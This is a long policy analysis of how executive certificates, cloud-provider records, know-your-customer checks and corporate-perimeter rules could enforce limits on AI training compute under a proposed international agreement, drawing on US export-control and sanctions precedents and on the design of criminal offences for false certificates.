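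The deadline for a correction should depend on the danger. If a run has passed its maximum or is about to, the company could have to pause it and report within 24 hours. The company could have five working days to correct a missing site or an error larger than the permitted margin, and it can correct smaller errors in the next certificate. The time limit should start when any manager who signed a sub-certification learns of the problem, so that staff can't extend it by not telling the chief executive. If the original signer has left, her successor should file the correction.

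Officers will correct honest mistakes more readily if they won't be punished for doing so. One US federal perjury statute is a limited precedent, since a witness can escape prosecution under it by admitting a false statement during the same court proceeding. Most courts also require that the lie hasn't yet substantially affected the case and that it isn't already clear the lie has been or will be exposed. Full protection would be too generous for an officer who lied deliberately, because she could deny a run while it was under way and confess once she had the model. It would be safer to protect honest errors completely and let a prompt confession reduce the sentence for a lie.

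### How often officers should sign

More frequent certificates shorten the time in which a violation can go unreported. With annual certificates alone, a run that finished in early January would go uncertified for almost 15 months. But an officer who signs something every day will stop reading it. In the US foreclosure scandal of 2010, an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he had signed up to 10,000 documents a month, mostly without checking them. Many were sworn statements that he had not read.

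The Commerce Department chose quarterly notices to balance timely information with a predictable workload. It estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that at most 15 companies were over its thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, even though no executive had to verify the contents personally.

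A large developer under the draft agreement could have many more events to report. A developer with 200 approved runs a year would need 400 signatures for separate pre-run certificates and completion reports, plus five for the quarterly and annual certificates, an average of more than one signature a day.

Most of those runs would probably be small. If 180 were below 10^23 FLOP, the head of compute could certify them in advance in a weekly list and report their results in the quarterly certificate. Each of the other 20 would have its own pre-run certificate and completion report. She would sign about 97 documents a year, or two a week, while the chief executive would sign five. Inspectors could test whether either of them reads the documents by asking, at an unannounced interview, what was in the last one.

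## Certificates from cloud providers and data-center operators

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has its own record of the rental, which the developer can't edit. Inspectors could compare a certificate from the provider with the developer's own. The provider's certificate could also reveal rentals that the developer's executives didn't know about, such as 64 chips that a product team rented for two weeks.

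Up to three outside companies may be involved: a landlord that supplies the building, power and cooling, an operator that installs the chips and keeps them running, and a cloud company that rents computing time to customers. Amazon fills all three roles at many of its sites, but a small cloud company may rent out chips that another firm operates in a third firm's building.

### What each company can honestly certify

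The last column of the table is a possible design, not existing law.

| Company | What it usually knows | What it usually doesn't know | What it could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Tenant, floor space, power supplied | Number and type of chips, who rents them | Every tenant above a set power level, with its monthly energy use |
| Operator | Chips and serial numbers, network layout, repairs, power per machine | Model, data, purpose | Every AI chip on site, how the chips were connected, and which company had the use of them each day |
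| Cloud company | Customer, payments, chips rented, hours billed | Model, data, purpose, and sometimes the customer's own customers | Each customer's chip-hours by day and chip type, and the identity checks it made |

The landlord knows the least, but it can usefully certify how much power it supplied, even if it has never seen the chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a hidden site with 400 chips would need roughly half a megawatt. Smaller sites are harder to identify this way. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared, and a cluster of that size draws only about 20 kilowatts. A few racks of ordinary servers can draw as much, so a list of every tenant above that level would include many with no AI chips.

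Power readings could in principle also show what kind of work a tenant does. Kimpson and colleagues tested a detection method on whole-building power, but it needs at least two readings a second, and billing meters usually record a total every 15 or 30 minutes. Inspectors would have to install a faster meter, and the landlord could then certify only that its staff had not interfered with that meter.

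According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulate AI, customers can fake much of their identity information but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the provider's records of the hardware and hours it bills for. Providers also monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly, and some record how busy each chip is. They don't normally keep or inspect customers' code and data.

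A cloud company can ask a customer what the chips are for and attach the answer to its certificate, but it should certify only that the customer gave that answer.

### Know-your-customer checks for computing

Chip-hours are of little use to inspectors if nobody knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out AI chips check their customers' identities, as banks do. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud.

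Under this scheme, a provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and owners, and check them against government registries. It would ask for a general description of what the customer plans to do with the chips and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets them. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that said it was serving a finished model. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. None of this requires access to code or data, since providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into FLOP.

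Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because they would have set the threshold at about the compute used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of customers were buying that much compute. Under the draft agreement, a run at the approval threshold takes about 7,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization, which costs roughly $21,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Many start-ups and university groups spend that much.

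An AI agreement would therefore need lighter checks for most customers. A provider could confirm the legal identity of anyone who rents more than 7,000 chip-hours in a quarter, and investigate a customer's owners and any subletting only above 70,000 chip-hours. That is enough for a training run of about 10^23 FLOP. Because customers often add chips after signing a contract, the provider would have to keep a running total and complete each check before the customer reached the threshold for it.

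### Estimating how much work a customer did, and what kind

Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could check the compute a developer reports against information from cloud providers about the size and type of the developer's workloads.

Providers can apply the hardware method to their own records to set an upper limit on the size of a customer's run. A customer that rents 500 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization gets about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The bill would be the same whether the customer used it for one run of that size or for 50 separate runs near the approval threshold.

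Workload classification is meant to identify the type of work a customer is running without looking inside it. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that the largest training runs would use tens of thousands of connected chips, keep them busy fairly constantly and exchange little data with the internet. It cites classifiers that were 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs. But researchers had mostly run those workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' workloads vary more.

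Even a classifier that is 95% accurate would produce many false accusations. Suppose a provider classifies 2,000 large rentals in a quarter, 20 of which are undeclared training, and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It flags 19 of the 20, along with 99 innocent customers, so about five out of six flags are wrong.

A customer may also disguise its work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. A provider should therefore certify that it ran an agreed test and reported every flag, but shouldn't have to certify that a customer did no training.

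### The US proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to requiring certificates from cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed two sets of duties for US cloud providers with foreign customers. (This is a separate proposal from the quarterly reporting rule for developers, which came eight months later.)

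First, each provider would have had to run a customer identification program and certify it every year. The provider would attest that it had reviewed the program, updated it for new services and threats, and recorded how often it failed to verify a customer and what happened next. Most of these statements described the provider's controls, so they could be true even if a customer was renting chips under a convincing false identity.

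The other duty was to report any known transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A provider would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates, and whoever filed the report would have had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete". A provider that later learned of an error would have had another 15 days to correct it.

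The proposal also distinguished the operator from the owner of the building. In one of its examples, Corporation A trains a model for a foreign customer on computers housed in Corporation C's building, and only Corporation A has to report the run.

A false or misleading certification would have been a violation. The maximum penalty for a willful violation was a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. But the provisions placed the duty to certify on the provider and didn't say which executive should sign.

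The rule never took effect, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists it as a proposal. Its legal basis for the training reports was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and its basis for the identity checks was mainly an order President Trump signed in January 2021. A 2026 Federal Register notice extending the underlying national emergency for another year still cites Trump's order and marks only Biden's as revoked. The Commerce Department could therefore still finalize the identity-check requirement, but would probably need a new order to require the training reports.

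The Cloud Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, has a similar aim but is much weaker. Cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). They could still choose not to find out what their customers were doing.

### Following a mismatch

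Suppose an AI agreement required certificates from both developers and cloud providers. A developer rents 300 H100s from one provider for the whole first quarter, or 300 × 24 × 90 = 648,000 chip-hours. The developer certifies 645,600 rented chip-hours and the provider certifies 669,504. The gap is 23,904 chip-hours, or 3.6% of the provider's figure.

The national regulator compares the daily records. On 14 days in February, the provider billed an extra 1,536 chip-hours a day, which is exactly 64 chips running around the clock. That accounts for 21,504 hours. The other 2,400 come from ten eight-chip servers that were each broken for 30 hours, which the developer should have counted but didn't. This looks like an honest error, and the developer can correct it.

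The regulator then asks about the 64 chips. The provider's records show that a product team paid for them from its own budget. The chips shared one fast network, stayed busy day and night and exchanged little data with the internet. The regulator asks the developer for the job logs.

If the logs show a training run above the approval threshold, the developer's certificate was false because it omitted the rented chips and the run, and stated that no such run had taken place. If the logs show that the team was testing a chatbot, the list of chips was still incomplete. In either case, investigators can now ask who knew about the rental.

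As with unexplained chip-hours, a percentage allowance would be too loose. Here, 1% of the provider's total is about 6,700 chip-hours, almost enough for a run at the approval threshold. A better rule would allow small, scattered differences but require an explanation for any block of chips that is missing for days.

A match between the two figures confirms only how many chips were used and for how long. If the developer had listed the 64 chips but described their work as inference, the totals would have matched, and inspectors would have needed the classifier or the logs to find the run.

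### Where the comparison fails

Matching certificates prove very little if one company controls both. Google trains models in its own data centers, so the same parent company would certify both the use and the supply of chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* also warns that developers with close financial ties to their providers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, may collude with them on false reports because both sides profit from fast progress. It suggests whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. Inspectors could also check other companies' records, including the chip maker's deliveries and the electricity supplier's bills.

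A developer can also split a run among several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that this would be hard for the next generation of models. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest runs and each generation needs about ten times as much compute as the last, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid detection at all of them.

That argument doesn't apply to the draft agreement, whose thresholds are far below today's largest runs. A developer could divide a run at the approval threshold among ten providers and pay each about $2,100. Training at all ten at once would be slow, because the chips would have to exchange results over the internet. But the developer could train at one provider for a day, copy the model to the next and continue there. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that a single actor may be coordinating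 all of a cloud provider's apparently separate customers.

Providers could catch some of this by pooling their records, but Egan and Heim point out that antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such information. If providers instead sent their certificates to the regulator, it could add up each customer's hours. The regulator would then know how much computing a customer bought, but not whether it went into one model. Finding that out would require each provider to classify its part of the work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) develops and stress-tests a classifier for this purpose. Adding up the hours also depends on the customer using one verifiable identity, which a customer can avoid by buying through shell companies.

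If a cloud company rents 1,000 chips to a reseller, the company's certificate names the reseller and not the developer that uses the chips. The US proposal would have required foreign resellers to check their own customers and report training runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on. A provider would have had to suspend a reseller that didn't fix its violations. Under an AI agreement, the reseller could sign its own certificate. If the provider billed the reseller for 500,000 chip-hours and the reseller's customers accounted for only 470,000, the reseller would have to show that the other 30,000 were idle.

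Confidential computing, an encryption-based security feature of chips such as the H100, prevents even the provider from reading a customer's code and data while the chips process them. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, so the comparison of hours still works. It cannot inspect the work itself without the customer's help. The feature might eventually let customers prove facts about a run, such as the compute it used, without revealing anything else, but *Governing Through the Cloud* cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in real data centers.

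### How much providers should be liable for

Industry groups objected to the 2024 proposal. The software association SIIA (2024), writing on behalf of a group of trade associations, argued that the identity checks would do little against malicious hackers and that their effects on privacy could erode foreign customers' trust in US providers. It asked the department to consider the AI reports separately. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule's definition of a provider "Ignores Market Realities on Customer Information Access".

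The objection about knowledge has some merit. The proposal defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer if a company had consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided them. In one example, a US company that invests in a foreign firm partly by giving it computing credits has to file a report if it has reason to believe the firm will use them to train a covered model. The training reports also had to describe any breaches in the past four years and how the trained model's weights (its parameters) were protected. A customer would often know this better than its cloud provider, so an executive at the provider who risked 20 years in prison might reasonably refuse to certify this information.

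The certificate would work best if it covered only records that providers already keep. An executive would certify that the attached list contains every customer above the threshold, with the chips and hours the company billed and the identity documents it checked. She would not certify anything about customers' models or purposes. If she left out a customer, prosecutors could compare her list with the company's invoices instead of arguing about what she should have suspected.

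This would also answer part of the privacy objection, since the certificate would contain no code or customer data. But the hours a company rents can reveal its plans to competitors, so only the regulator and treaty inspectors should see them. Providers could report customers below the threshold as a single total.

A certificate limited to existing records gives providers a reason to keep fewer of them. The implementing law should therefore specify which records they must keep and for how long. It should also require a provider to report any violation that its staff actually know about. For example, if an engineer repairing a customer's crashed training run learns that the run has no approval, the provider should have to report it, even if its certificate covers only chip-hours.

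## Subsidiaries, affiliates and offshore training

An executive can truthfully certify her own company's compliance while another company carries out a forbidden training run. The draft certificate covers chips that "the company" owned or rented and training runs carried out for it, but a large AI developer is usually a group of companies with partners, suppliers and investors. The implementing law has to define which of these entities the certificate covers.

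A developer can train through a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal person with its own directors and contracts. The developer can also take a minority stake in a joint venture, so that no partner regards the venture's training runs as its own. It can pay a contractor to train a model and hand over the finished weights, or spin off the company that did the training shortly before the reporting date. It can also move the training to a lab in a country outside the agreement, where nobody has to sign a certification.

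Companies use all these structures for ordinary reasons, such as tax, local law or sharing the cost of chips. Vague rules about which entities a certification covers would therefore confuse honest officers as well as help dishonest ones.

### Five tests on one invented group

Harrow is a hypothetical developer in a treaty state. In the first quarter, five companies connected with it each use 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model without approval.

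- Foreign subsidiary: Harrow owns all of it. The subsidiary paid for the run out of its own revenue and kept the model.
- Joint venture: Harrow owns 40% and two partners own 30% each. Harrow's engineers decide what the venture trains, but all three owners must agree on its budget, so none of them includes it in its group accounts. The partners paid for the chips, and Harrow received a copy of the model.
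- Contractor: Harrow owns none of it and has no say in how it works. Harrow paid for the compute and received the model.
- Spin-off: Harrow owned all of this company until 20 March, when it gave the shares to its own shareholders. Harrow had paid the cloud bill in advance, and the spun-off company kept the model.
- Founder's lab: Harrow's founder controls Harrow through special voting shares. He also owns a lab in a country outside the treaty and paid for its chips himself. Harrow's products use the lab's model over the internet, but Harrow never receives a copy.

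The table applies five possible tests. The ownership test is whether Harrow owned at least half of the company on 31 March, and the control test is whether Harrow could start or stop the company's runs on that date. The accounts test is whether Harrow's consolidated accounts, which combine a parent's figures with its subsidiaries', include the company for any part of the quarter. The other two tests are whether Harrow itself paid for the compute and whether it received the model.

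| Run | Majority ownership | Actual control | Consolidated accounts | Paid for the compute | Received the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiary | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Joint venture | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Contractor | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Spin-off | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Founder's lab | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

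Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply, and here it covers one run in five. Consolidated accounts also cover the spin-off, because they include a subsidiary's results up to the day it leaves the group. However, accountants may leave out a subsidiary that is too small to matter to investors, and each of these runs would cost about $1.3 million at $3 per chip-hour, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. An AI law could start from the accountants' list of companies, but it would have to add the small subsidiaries back.

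Actual control is closer to the agreement's purpose, since whoever can stop a run can prevent a violation. But it is easier to dispute, because whether Harrow controls the joint venture depends on the shareholders' agreement and on who directs the engineers. Applying the ownership and control tests to every day of the quarter, as the draft certificate does with chips, would also cover the spin-off.

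Tests based on who pays for training and who receives the model cover the contractor, but without limits they would cover too many other people. A bank that lends to a start-up in a sense pays for its compute, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model receives it. The law could count a payment only if the payer knew it was for training, and count receipt of a model only if, before the training run ended, the company had arranged to receive unpublished weights.

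The founder's lab falls outside all five tests because they cover only what Harrow owns, runs, buys or gets. A test of common control would start from the founder instead. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses such a test to decide which developers are large. It counts as an affiliate any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* explains that a developer is large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lab with $20 million in revenue therefore counts as large if its parent has $2 billion. But the law adds up affiliates' revenue, not their training runs, so it is a precedent for how to define an affiliate but not for a group-wide certificate.

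The best perimeter for an AI agreement would probably include every company that the group majority-owned or controlled on any day of the quarter, every company under common control with the group, and every training run elsewhere that the group paid for or whose results it arranged to receive.

Harrow's chief executive can demand logs from a subsidiary but not from a contractor, and the founder may tell her nothing about his lab. For companies outside her control, she could certify that an attached schedule lists every payment the group made for training elsewhere and every unpublished model the group received, since she can check both. The founder would have to sign the certification for his own lab.

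### Ownership rules in sanctions and export control

US sanctions law has used an ownership test for years. When the Treasury freezes the assets of people or companies on its main sanctions list, the freeze also covers any company in which they together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly.

The rule is clear enough for a bank to apply, but an owner can avoid it by selling down to 49%. The Treasury has sometimes required more than a reduced stake. After it sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska in 2018, his energy and metals group En+ had to cut his stake from about 70% to about 45%, limit his voting rights and accept a board with a majority of independent directors to get off the list.

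In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copied the 50% test for its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies generally need a licence to supply with US technology. The new Affiliates Rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations hold a combined stake of at least 50% (BIS, 2025).

The rule applies separately at each level of ownership. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, gives an example in which two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, which in turn owns 50% of a fourth. The rule covers the fourth company, although the listed owners' combined share of it is only 25%. The rule would not cover a company that a listed firm controls with a 49% stake, or a listed firm's unlisted parent.

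One part of the rule would suit an AI agreement well. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but can't find out the size of the owner's stake must get a licence. A similar requirement for certificates would make a company include any affiliate whose ownership it couldn't establish, so it would gain no advantage from a complicated structure.

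There is almost no record of how the Affiliates Rule works, because it was in force for only about six weeks before the United States suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. A government could make a similar concession on an AI agreement if only its own implementing law defined which entities were covered, so the agreement itself should define them too.

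Some enforcement of older export rules has involved subsidiaries. In February 2026, BIS (2026) announced that Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 shipments, worth about $126 million, to a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The penalty was the legal maximum and the second-highest in BIS's history. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) concludes that sending the equipment through the subsidiary was no defence.

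The US rules applied to the equipment wherever in the corporate group it was, and an AI law could apply to chips in the same way. But the Applied Materials case would have been a poor one for prosecuting a false certificate. The company attributed the shipments, made between November 2020 and July 2022, to its misunderstanding of the rules (Applied Materials, 2026). The bureau can impose civil penalties for honest mistakes, but an executive who had certified compliance because of the same misunderstanding would not have lied.

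### Training abroad in 2025 and 2026

Chinese developers have already moved some of their training to other countries. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers (recounted in 황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). The companies rented the chips for this training from foreign operators.

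Egan and Heim had wanted to close a gap in export controls. Sending advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary required a licence. Renting computing from a foreign-owned data center seems to have been generally lawful, although some uses, such as training models for military intelligence, already required a licence.

The bureau moved to close this gap in November 2026, aiming to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to supply significant computing "to or for" a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The law firm adds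 that the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements are contestable.

This perimeter combines ownership with a test of who receives the computing. According to 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, it also covers computing that a Chinese company gets indirectly through a third party. If a data center later switches from a permitted customer to a restricted one, the rule can apply again, even to an owner that had no part in the original export. That would cover some spin-offs and contract changes that a test on a single date would miss.

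The rule's size limit would be too high for the draft agreement. The rule applies above a total processing performance of 12 million, a US measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips would reach the agreement's approval threshold in about nine hours and its ceiling in about 39 days. The rule combines data centers' computing only if they are linked closely enough to work as one, so a company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of three unconnected sites and stay below the limit.

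Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to tell who is behind a cluster. The United States put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List on 23 November (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the listing cites a "significant risk" of diverting chips to unauthorised users but doesn't state that any diversion took place.

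The published links between Alibaba and Megaspeed consist of computing contracts, deposits and a pledge of equipment, not shares. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024, giving Apex a claim on it if the subsidiary broke its contract. Internal records reviewed by Reuters list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences.

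An ownership test starting from Alibaba would cover Apex but nothing beyond it. A payment test would at least have required Apex to declare the deposits and their purpose. On the public evidence, this could be a large and lawful rental, an evasion of export controls, or some of each. Investigations in Singapore and the United States are still under way.

Prosecutors have alleged much clearer evasion in other cases. Alvarez & Marsal summarise a March 2026 indictment that accuses a co-founder of a US technology company of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China through a Southeast Asian intermediary. Another indictment that month concerned a front company in Thailand. Both allege chip smuggling, and neither depends on where anyone trained a model.

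An AI agreement would need to draw the line differently from export law. Moving a training run from California to Malaysia is harmless if both countries belong to the agreement and the run is approved and listed on a certificate. It becomes evasion if the company arranges the move so that no certificate lists the run. Moving a run to a country outside the agreement would be lawful unless the implementing law also forbade companies to train, or pay others to train, in such countries. The law should forbid this, because otherwise Harrow could openly avoid the ceiling.

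### Group certificates and anti-avoidance clauses

A group-wide certificate would cover foreign subsidiaries, joint ventures and, if it applied to every day of the quarter, units spun off during the quarter. But the parent's chief executive may be unable to get their records. China's Data Security Law, for instance, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

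Each subsidiary in a treaty state could certify its figures to that state's government. The parent's chief executive would then certify that her list of companies is complete and that she knows of no training run missing from their certificates. Every partner in a joint venture should have to list the venture's runs, so that none can assume another has done it. Numbering each run would keep regulators from counting it more than once.

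Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company can't weaken its certificates by reincorporating or moving its offices abroad. Congress included this clause when several US companies had recently moved their legal home to Bermuda to save tax. It has probably mattered little in practice, because the duty to certify depends on filing reports with the US securities regulator, so foreign companies with shares listed in New York sign the same certificates. An AI law could copy the clause, but it would apply only when the company itself moves, so Harrow could avoid it by moving only its training abroad.

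A broader anti-avoidance clause could read: "A run belongs in a company's certificate if a transfer, contract or change of domicile would otherwise exclude it, and avoiding certification was a main purpose of that step." Tax authorities use similar rules against artificial arrangements. But a main purpose is hard to prove, and people should be able to tell in advance what they can go to prison for. It would be fairer to let the regulator use the clause to add a run and demand a corrected certificate. The officer would commit a crime only if she knowingly certified something false.

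Fixed rules can settle many cases without an inquiry into purpose. For example, a run that started while a company belonged to a group could stay on the parent's certificate until the run ended. Suppose Harrow's spin-off had used 3 × 10^23 FLOP by 20 March and used the other 3 × 10^23 as an independent company. Harrow would still have to report all 6 × 10^23, and the law would require the separation agreement to give Harrow's officers access to the logs.

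Compute from related runs also has to be counted together. Harrow's subsidiary could train a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and pass it to the joint venture, which trains it with another 6 × 10^23. Each company stays below the ceiling, but the model's training has used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The draft certificate already names the model each run started from. When a model passes between companies, the law would also have to require the provider to share the model's compute record and the recipient to add its own training to that total.

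This method tracks the model's weights, so it doesn't work if only the model's answers cross the border. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a more capable model's answers. The founder's lab could train a model far above the ceiling and sell its answers to Harrow, which would use them to train a smaller model below the ceiling. Under the EU's counting rules, Harrow would have to include the compute that generated the answers, but not the much larger amount that trained the lab's model. Harrow's certificate should identify any outside model whose answers Harrow used for training. Inspectors could then refuse approval if that model's training had exceeded the ceiling.

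### Market access and countries outside the agreement

Treaty states can't order a lab in a non-member country to sign a certificate, but they could make one covering its whole corporate group a condition of buying AI chips, renting data centers or selling AI services in their markets. Sarbanes-Oxley works similarly, since a foreign company that wants a US listing has to have its executives sign certificates.

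Recent export controls suggest the threat of losing access can change behavior quickly. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia expects data centers on its territory to follow the US rules. After the Entity List decision, the data-center company DayOne cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

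Moonshot, a Chinese developer, thinks that losing its overseas computing could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a rule that was then a week old. A developer that releases models less often may also still be training them.

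Governments could also act on the money. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would require Americans to notify the Treasury of some investments in foreign companies that work on listed technologies, and would prohibit others. Under an AI agreement, a similar rule could cover anyone in a treaty state who pays for training in a country outside it, including Harrow's founder. (Whether prosecutors could reach him while he lives abroad depends on national law.)

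Market access gives treaty states less influence over a lab that doesn't need customers there. It is also hard to exclude a model whose weights anyone can download. If the founder's lab already has 1,000 H100s, it can reach the ceiling in about a month without buying more chips, and it can use the resulting model for its own research without selling anything.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to extend to every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They expect the two countries could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refuse.

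If a country stays outside the treaty, certificates from companies in treaty states can still reveal their links to it, such as cross-border payments, chip shipments and model transfers. But the certificates provide no information about a lab there that has its own chips, money and staff. Treaty states would have to find that lab through intelligence and try to limit its growth by controlling the supply of new chips.

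## How national law makes a false certificate a crime

A treaty binds states, not the people who run companies. Scher and colleagues' draft and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) are both agreements among states. Before an executive can go to prison for a false certificate, her state must join the agreement and promise to legislate. Its legislature must pass a statute that requires the certificate and makes lying in it a crime. A national prosecutor must then charge her and prove the case in court.

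The draft agreement already requires each state to create or empower an agency that penalises people and organisations for prohibited research. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter it, and the state must pass any statutes this requires. The clause sets no minimum sentence and doesn't cover false declarations, so an agreement with executive certificates would need a similar clause for false certificates.

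A note in an online version of the draft suggests that states could treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which might bring it before the International Criminal Court. That would bypass national prosecutors, but neither the United States nor China is a member of the court, and few governments would consider a false chip count as serious as torture.

Implementing laws can take years to pass. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American chemical companies filed their first declarations in 2000. The draft AI agreement gives states 120 days to submit their registers of chips. A state that took as long as the United States did would have no specific penalty for false certificates during the years when inspectors most needed an accurate starting count.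 It could not backdate the statute, since most legal systems forbid retroactive criminal laws. Requiring states to pass the implementing law before they join would be safer.

Copying the treaty's words into the statute causes a different problem, because a treaty can describe a training run loosely and leave diplomats to sort out the difficult cases, but a criminal statute has to tell people in advance what they may not do. Congress copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon into federal law, and prosecutors then used that law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and given her a minor burn on the thumb. In 2014, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress hadn't made clear that the law covered a local assault.

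### The parts of the offence

The following draft is original, and its maximum sentences are suggestions.

1. A certifying officer commits an offence if she signs a certificate that she knows is false in a material respect, or misleading because of what it leaves out. Maximum: ten years in prison.
2. She commits a lesser offence if she is aware of a substantial risk that the certificate is false in a material respect and signs without taking reasonable steps to find out. Maximum: three years.
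3. Anyone who knowingly causes an officer to sign a false certificate commits an offence, even if the officer is innocent. Maximum: ten years.
4. An officer commits an offence if, without reasonable excuse, she files neither a certificate nor a statement of refusal by the deadline. Maximum: one year, or ten if she meant to hide a violation.

A prosecutor using clause 1 would have to show that the law required this officer to make the statement and that the statement was false. The register of certifying officers would help prove the first point. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer replied that his company had had one for about six months. He had also had a personal account for nearly five years, but the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true.

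An officer could do the same with a list of sites. "The company has chips at the following four sites" is literally true even if the company has chips at five. The word "every" in the draft certificate makes the omission a false statement, and the words "misleading because of what it leaves out" in the offence cover omissions that the certificate's wording doesn't.

Materiality should rarely be in dispute. US courts treat a false statement to the government as material if it could have influenced an official's decision, even if it didn't. A certificate that omits a hidden warehouse easily meets that test. Under the tiered rule proposed for compute figures, any figure the officer knew was false would also be material.

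Clause 3 is there because staff can deceive an honest officer. US law already treats someone who willfully causes another person to commit a criminal act as if he had done it himself. German law has a gap where a statute applies only to people in a particular position, such as a company's legal representatives. A subordinate generally can't be the main offender under such a statute, and he can't be an accomplice unless the person he helped acted intentionally. An engineer who tricked his chief executive into signing might therefore escape liability for the certification offence.

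### Knowledge, recklessness and strict liability

Suppose a chief executive certifies the first quarter's list of sites, and inspectors later find that it omits a warehouse with 400 chips. The cases in the table differ only in what she knew and did before signing.

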